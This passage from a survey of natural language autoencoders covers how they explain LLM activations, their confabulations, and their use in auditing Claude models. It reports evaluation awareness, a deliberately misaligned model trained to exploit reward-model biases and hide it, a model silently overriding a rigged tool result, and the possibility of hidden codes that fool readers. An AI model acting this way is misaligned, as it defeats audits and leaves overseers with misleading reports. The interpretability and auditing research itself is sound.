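| Run the verbalizer without activations, or with those from another input | The verbalizer used its own knowledge or a habitual answer |
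| Keep the text the same and change the target model | The verbalizer recovered the text |
| Teach facts to only one of the two models | The verbalizer reported its own knowledge as the target model's |
| Ask about models or inputs for which the answer is false | The verbalizer gives the same answer too often |
| Reverse the order of the options and compare their probabilities | The wording of the question determined the answer |

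False positives can make a verbalizer look better than it is. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, descriptions of Qwen2.5-7B models that were hiding some other word mentioned "book" 40% of the time, so a high success rate for the model hiding "book" meant little. The order of options also matters when a question offers only two, because a language model may favour whichever comes last. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used an oracle to ask whether a model believed it was in an evaluation or in deployment. The researchers therefore asked with the options in both orders and averaged the results.

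A verbalizer that passes all these checks has reported information that the activations contain, but the target model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes as the verbalizer's answer implies. In one such test, suppressing the date neurons corrected the comparison of 9.11 with 9.9, which showed that the model had been using them.

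## Natural language autoencoders, 2026

Training an activation oracle requires questions with known answers, but nobody knows the answers for most of what an activation contains. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) presented a verbalizer trained without such questions. A natural language autoencoder is a pair of models, one trained to describe an activation in words and the other to rebuild the activation from the description alone. A description counts as good if the rebuilt activation is close to the original. Any text can therefore supply training data, but a description can meet this standard without being true.

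### From activation to text and back

The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer's prompt asks for four or five short pieces of text about a vector. It also contains a special token, and the program replaces that token's embedding, the vector that normally represents it, with the activation h. The verbalizer then writes an explanation z. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from. It takes z as input, and a learned linear map converts its activation at the last token into an estimate of h, written AR(z).

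An untrained copy produces nonsense when it receives an activation in place of an embedding, so training begins with a warm start. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 which features of each text a language model would use to predict what came next. The verbalizer learned to write Claude's summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learned to produce that activation from the summary. Claude saw only the text, not the activation, so its summaries were guesses about what the activation contained.

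The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and those with a high reward become more likely. The verbalizer's basic reward is

−‖h − AR(z)‖²,

so it learns to write explanations that lead to accurate reconstructions. The reconstructor learns to reduce the same error by ordinary regression. A penalty keeps the verbalizer close to its behaviour after the warm start. Without the warm start, some early runs ended in garbled text even though reconstruction was improving.

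The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. This is R² for vectors. If guessing h̄ every time gives an error of 0.5 and the autoencoder's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. It was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training, for autoencoders built on Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Each doubling of the number of training steps added about the same amount.

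Chalnev (2026) independently arrived at nearly the same method in *Cycle consistent activation oracles*, using Qwen3-8B, but was less optimistic about it. Linear probes did better than the descriptions on all six classification tasks, for example scoring 88.5% against 72.5% on sentiment. For arithmetic problems with two-digit answers, a probe found the first digit of the answer in the activation every time. The descriptions contained that digit in 52% of cases and never gave the full answer, so the verbalizer left out information that the activation held.

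### Editing an explanation to change a rhyme

An explanation from an autoencoder can be tested by editing it, because the reconstructor turns the edited text into a new activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model usually follows with a line about a rabbit. The explanation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference Δ between the results. Then they changed the activation at the line break to

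h + α · ‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength of the change. With a large enough α, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

This shows that the reconstructor can turn words into activations that affect the output. It is weaker evidence that the original explanation was right, because a vector made from text about mice might promote the word "mouse" in any poem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledged this and ran another test that avoids the problem. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered the model with the difference between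 the two reconstructed vectors, it gave odd numbers more often than with a random vector. The edit contained no particular number, so it can't have worked by promoting a word from the explanation.

They concluded that the explanation had captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld (2026) offer a weaker reading in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. The vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would to a prompt that penalized even numbers. On this reading, the test shows that the activation affects the choice, but the activation could represent the instructions or be a disposition towards some outputs rather than a belief. The set-up was also fragile, and the experiment did not seem to replicate on Anthropic's public service.

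### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the autoencoders in its safety audit of Opus 4.6 before release. They were most clearly successful in the study of early versions of the model that sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the model answered in Russian after the user mentioned vodka. However, the explanations included references to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced it with "champagne". In five such conversations, each with a different language, the explanations included the correct language well before the model used it and almost never included others.

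This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect that someone had translated the prompts in the fine-tuning data into English but left the responses in the original language. They later found examples of this in the data. Anyone with access to the data could check the finding without trusting the autoencoder.

In another case, Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and used that number instead of the tool's result, and an attribution graph supported this.

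The audit also looked for evaluation awareness, which is when a model represents its situation as a test. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could pass an audit and then behave differently in use. The researchers took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if the explanation for any of them referred to an evaluation. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the method, reports awareness on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, in 16% of tests for destructive actions while coding, and in less than 1% of real conversations on claude.ai. In the destructive-action tests, the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

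Nobody can observe what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the rates moved as expected. Steering the model towards evaluation awareness raised them, and steering it away lowered them. Making the prompts more realistic lowered them or left them unchanged. Šekrst and Geld object that an activation representing artificial prompts or the format of a benchmark would have changed in the same way. The rates are also not probabilities. They depend on the choice of 50 tokens, and on a test about blackmail they were lower than the share of responses in which the model openly mentioned being tested.

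Anthropic has continued to use the method. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that the method revealed cases during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 where the model appeared to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor the response mentioned.

### An auditing benchmark

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a test with a known answer, using a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had deliberately misaligned. Its training texts described a fictitious Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because the study listed a preference for chocolate as one of the biases. An auditing program based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find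 the common motive behind such habits.

Anthropic reports that the auditor, without access to the training data, succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. In an earlier version of the benchmark, they had succeeded only when their own training data included the texts about the fictitious study.

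Most audits still failed, with a success rate of 12 to 15%. The choice of layer also mattered, since autoencoders trained on a later layer identified individual biases but not the motive. When the auditor could search the texts that described the study, without the later training data, it did well by searching and the autoencoder added nothing.

The verbalizer may also have relied on its own memory. It started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained the fictitious study, and it could have named the study after recognising one of the habits. For an auditor, this matters less than it did in the LatentQA tests, because here the memory came from the model under investigation. But the possibility makes the result weaker evidence that the information was in the activation.

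### False claims and false starting points

The explanations contain many false statements, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call confabulations. They ran the Opus 4.6 autoencoder on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 check each claim about that text. About 64% of claims about the text's theme were true, compared with 28% of those about people, places or other entities and 24% of those about details such as quotations. Many of the false claims were related to the text's subject. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, one explanation named a real collection of such records that the text didn't mention.

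The share of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, although reconstruction improved. Claims about the model's own reasoning are harder to check, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that these claims may also be false.

Since the warm start uses Claude's guesses, the final explanations might depend on what Claude happened to write. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication* (Denamganaï, 2026) tests this in a replication on Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers trained one autoencoder normally. For another, they told Claude to make every statement in its summaries false, so it wrote, for instance, that a Latin American textile art had originated in Portuguese fishing villages. After training, another Claude model judged how many of each autoencoder's claims were plausible, meaning true of the input text or the world.

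| Summaries for the warm start | FVE after warm start | Final FVE | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The autoencoder that started from false statements reconstructed activations almost as well as the normal one, while 99.3% of its claims remained implausible. Reinforcement learning made its claims slightly more truthful but made the normal autoencoder's claims less truthful. The normal autoencoder's claims were also far less accurate than those of the autoencoder for Opus 4.6, even though the latter had a lower FVE (0.61). The models and judges differed, but a higher FVE doesn't guarantee more truthful explanations.

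Reinforcement learning did remove content that didn't help reconstruction. In another version, the researchers added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary, and it disappeared from the explanations within 100 training steps. An explanation has a limited length, and a sentence that is the same for every activation takes up space without helping to distinguish one activation from another. The false statements survived because they varied with the text.

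### Why false text can reconstruct an activation

The reward depends only on the distance between two vectors, not on whether the explanation matches the input or the target model's computation. Suppose a verbalizer writes "cat" for every activation about dogs and "dog" for every activation about cats, and the reconstructor has learned to swap the words back. The reconstructions are as good as before, even though every explanation is false. Denamganaï proves more generally that if the verbalizer relabels its texts in any consistent way and the reconstructor undoes the relabelling, no score based on reconstruction changes, even though a person who takes the words literally is misled.

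Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes, like those in L2X's selections, by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor doesn't depend much on exact wording. But these tests would probably miss a code that consistently swapped meanings, because a good paraphrase or translation would preserve the swap.

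A full swap is unlikely after a warm start in ordinary English. The results on Qwen suggest a simpler cause, that a few true elements account for most of the reconstruction. Even when told to write only falsehoods, Claude nearly always quoted the text's last word correctly. The final paragraph of an explanation, which concerns the last token, also contributes by far the most to reconstruction. An autoencoder whose warm start used only that paragraph of Claude's summaries reached an FVE of 0.67.

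False details in an explanation can also help the reconstructor. In an informal experiment on Qwen3.6-27B, about 90% of the specific names, numbers and quotations in the explanations had no support in the input. Replacing these details with others of the same type lowered FVE by 0.219 on average, while rewriting the topic and style lowered it by 0.072. If the text is about Mike and the explanation mentions James, the explanation still provides the information that a man's name appears at that point.

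Šekrst and Geld describe the general problem as a difference between identifying an activation and describing it. Chalnev's results show that this difference can be large. When the encoder turned each description back into a vector, the nearest of 1,000 activations was the right one 95.7% of the time. But one description mentioned Sarah giving away marbles when the text was about Alice giving apples to Bob.

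### Telling true accounts from false ones

Denamganaï measured whether explanations help a reader decide what is true. For each of about 95 conversations, a language model wrote a short true account and up to eight false versions that changed one or two facts. Another language model then tried to pick the true account, using either the autoencoder's explanation or the conversation itself. Some false versions are easy to reject without any evidence, so Denamganaï also ran the test with explanations from other conversations as a baseline. The score is the improvement over this baseline when the model has evidence from the right conversation, as a fraction of the largest possible improvement.

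The score was 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B with the explanation, compared with 92 to 100% with the conversation. For Qwen, most methods that used the explanation scored 58 to 74% on the easier task of matching an account to the right conversation. So the explanations contained enough to recognise a conversation but little to determine its details. Private codes don't account for this, since Gemma's reconstructor got at least as much from Qwen's explanations as Qwen's own did.

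Anyone with the conversation can check such facts without an autoencoder, so Denamganaï also tested whether the explanations revealed that a hint had changed a model's answer, which the text doesn't settle. The models answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's opinion, and again without it. A linear probe on the activation distinguished answers the hint had changed from those it hadn't with an AUC of 0.72 to 0.87, where guessing gives 0.5. None of the explanations for either model mentioned the hint. Denamganaï examined only one token in each prompt, though, so explanations at other tokens might have mentioned it.

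Results were better on the hidden-word task, where text inversion doesn't help. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* applied autoencoders, without retraining them, to twelve fine-tuned models that were hiding a word. The explanations contained the word at 14 to 27% of positions. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that describing the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's recovered the word for most of the models tested. An autoencoder's explanation can therefore contain information that isn't in the text, at least when fine-tuning has made that information prominent in the activations.

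### Reading rules and rewards for accuracy

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give four rules for using the explanations:

- Read them for themes, and don't rely on single claims.
- Give more weight to a claim that recurs at several nearby tokens, because true claims recur more often than false ones.
- Check claims about the input against the input.
- Confirm important findings by another method.

They also tried using the reconstructor to check claims. Deleting a true claim from an explanation increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, but only on average, so this is a poor test of any one claim.

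The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, and this much computation makes the rule about recurring claims harder to follow. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing averaged the activations over a stretch of text and described the average. Averaging helped reveal when Qwen3-8B had invented a fact, because the signs were spread over the whole passage, but it made hidden words harder to find, because they showed up mainly at the token that opens the model's response.

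Bazzani and Mossing also changed the reward so that it depends partly on accuracy. Claude Opus 4.8 compares each explanation with the text and with several continuations written by the target model, and gives it a score s from 1 to 9. The program then adds

β · (s − 5) / 4

to the reconstruction reward, with β chosen so that the new term accounts for about half the variation in the total. When they penalized false claims throughout training, the verbalizer learned to avoid errors by being vague. An explanation of a text about a university's Korean programme, for instance, became "academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation". They therefore added the term only for the last 50 of 550 steps. The share of accurate claims rose substantially, with only a small increase in vagueness. The one clear cost was that the autoencoder became less likely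 to mention concepts that the researchers had artificially added to the activations.

This reward covers only claims that the judge can check against text. It neither rewards nor penalizes claims about the target model's reasoning, so their accuracy could improve only indirectly. Neither the accuracy reward nor any other change to the method helped much on a test similar to Denamganaï's, in which a judge used the explanation to decide whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. The success of Denamganaï's probes is evidence against that, although the two studies used different models and prompts.

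They got a more favourable result when they asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written or an essayist's native language. For almost every wording of the question, the model did better with explanations of its own activations than with the text itself. This suggests that the activations contain information that the model doesn't use when asked directly. However, the verbalizer may have inferred some of the answers itself from text it recovered from the activations.

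All of Bazzani and Mossing's test scores rose during the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. After that, the explanations became less informative about when a book was written and how the model had solved a mathematics problem, even though reconstruction kept improving.
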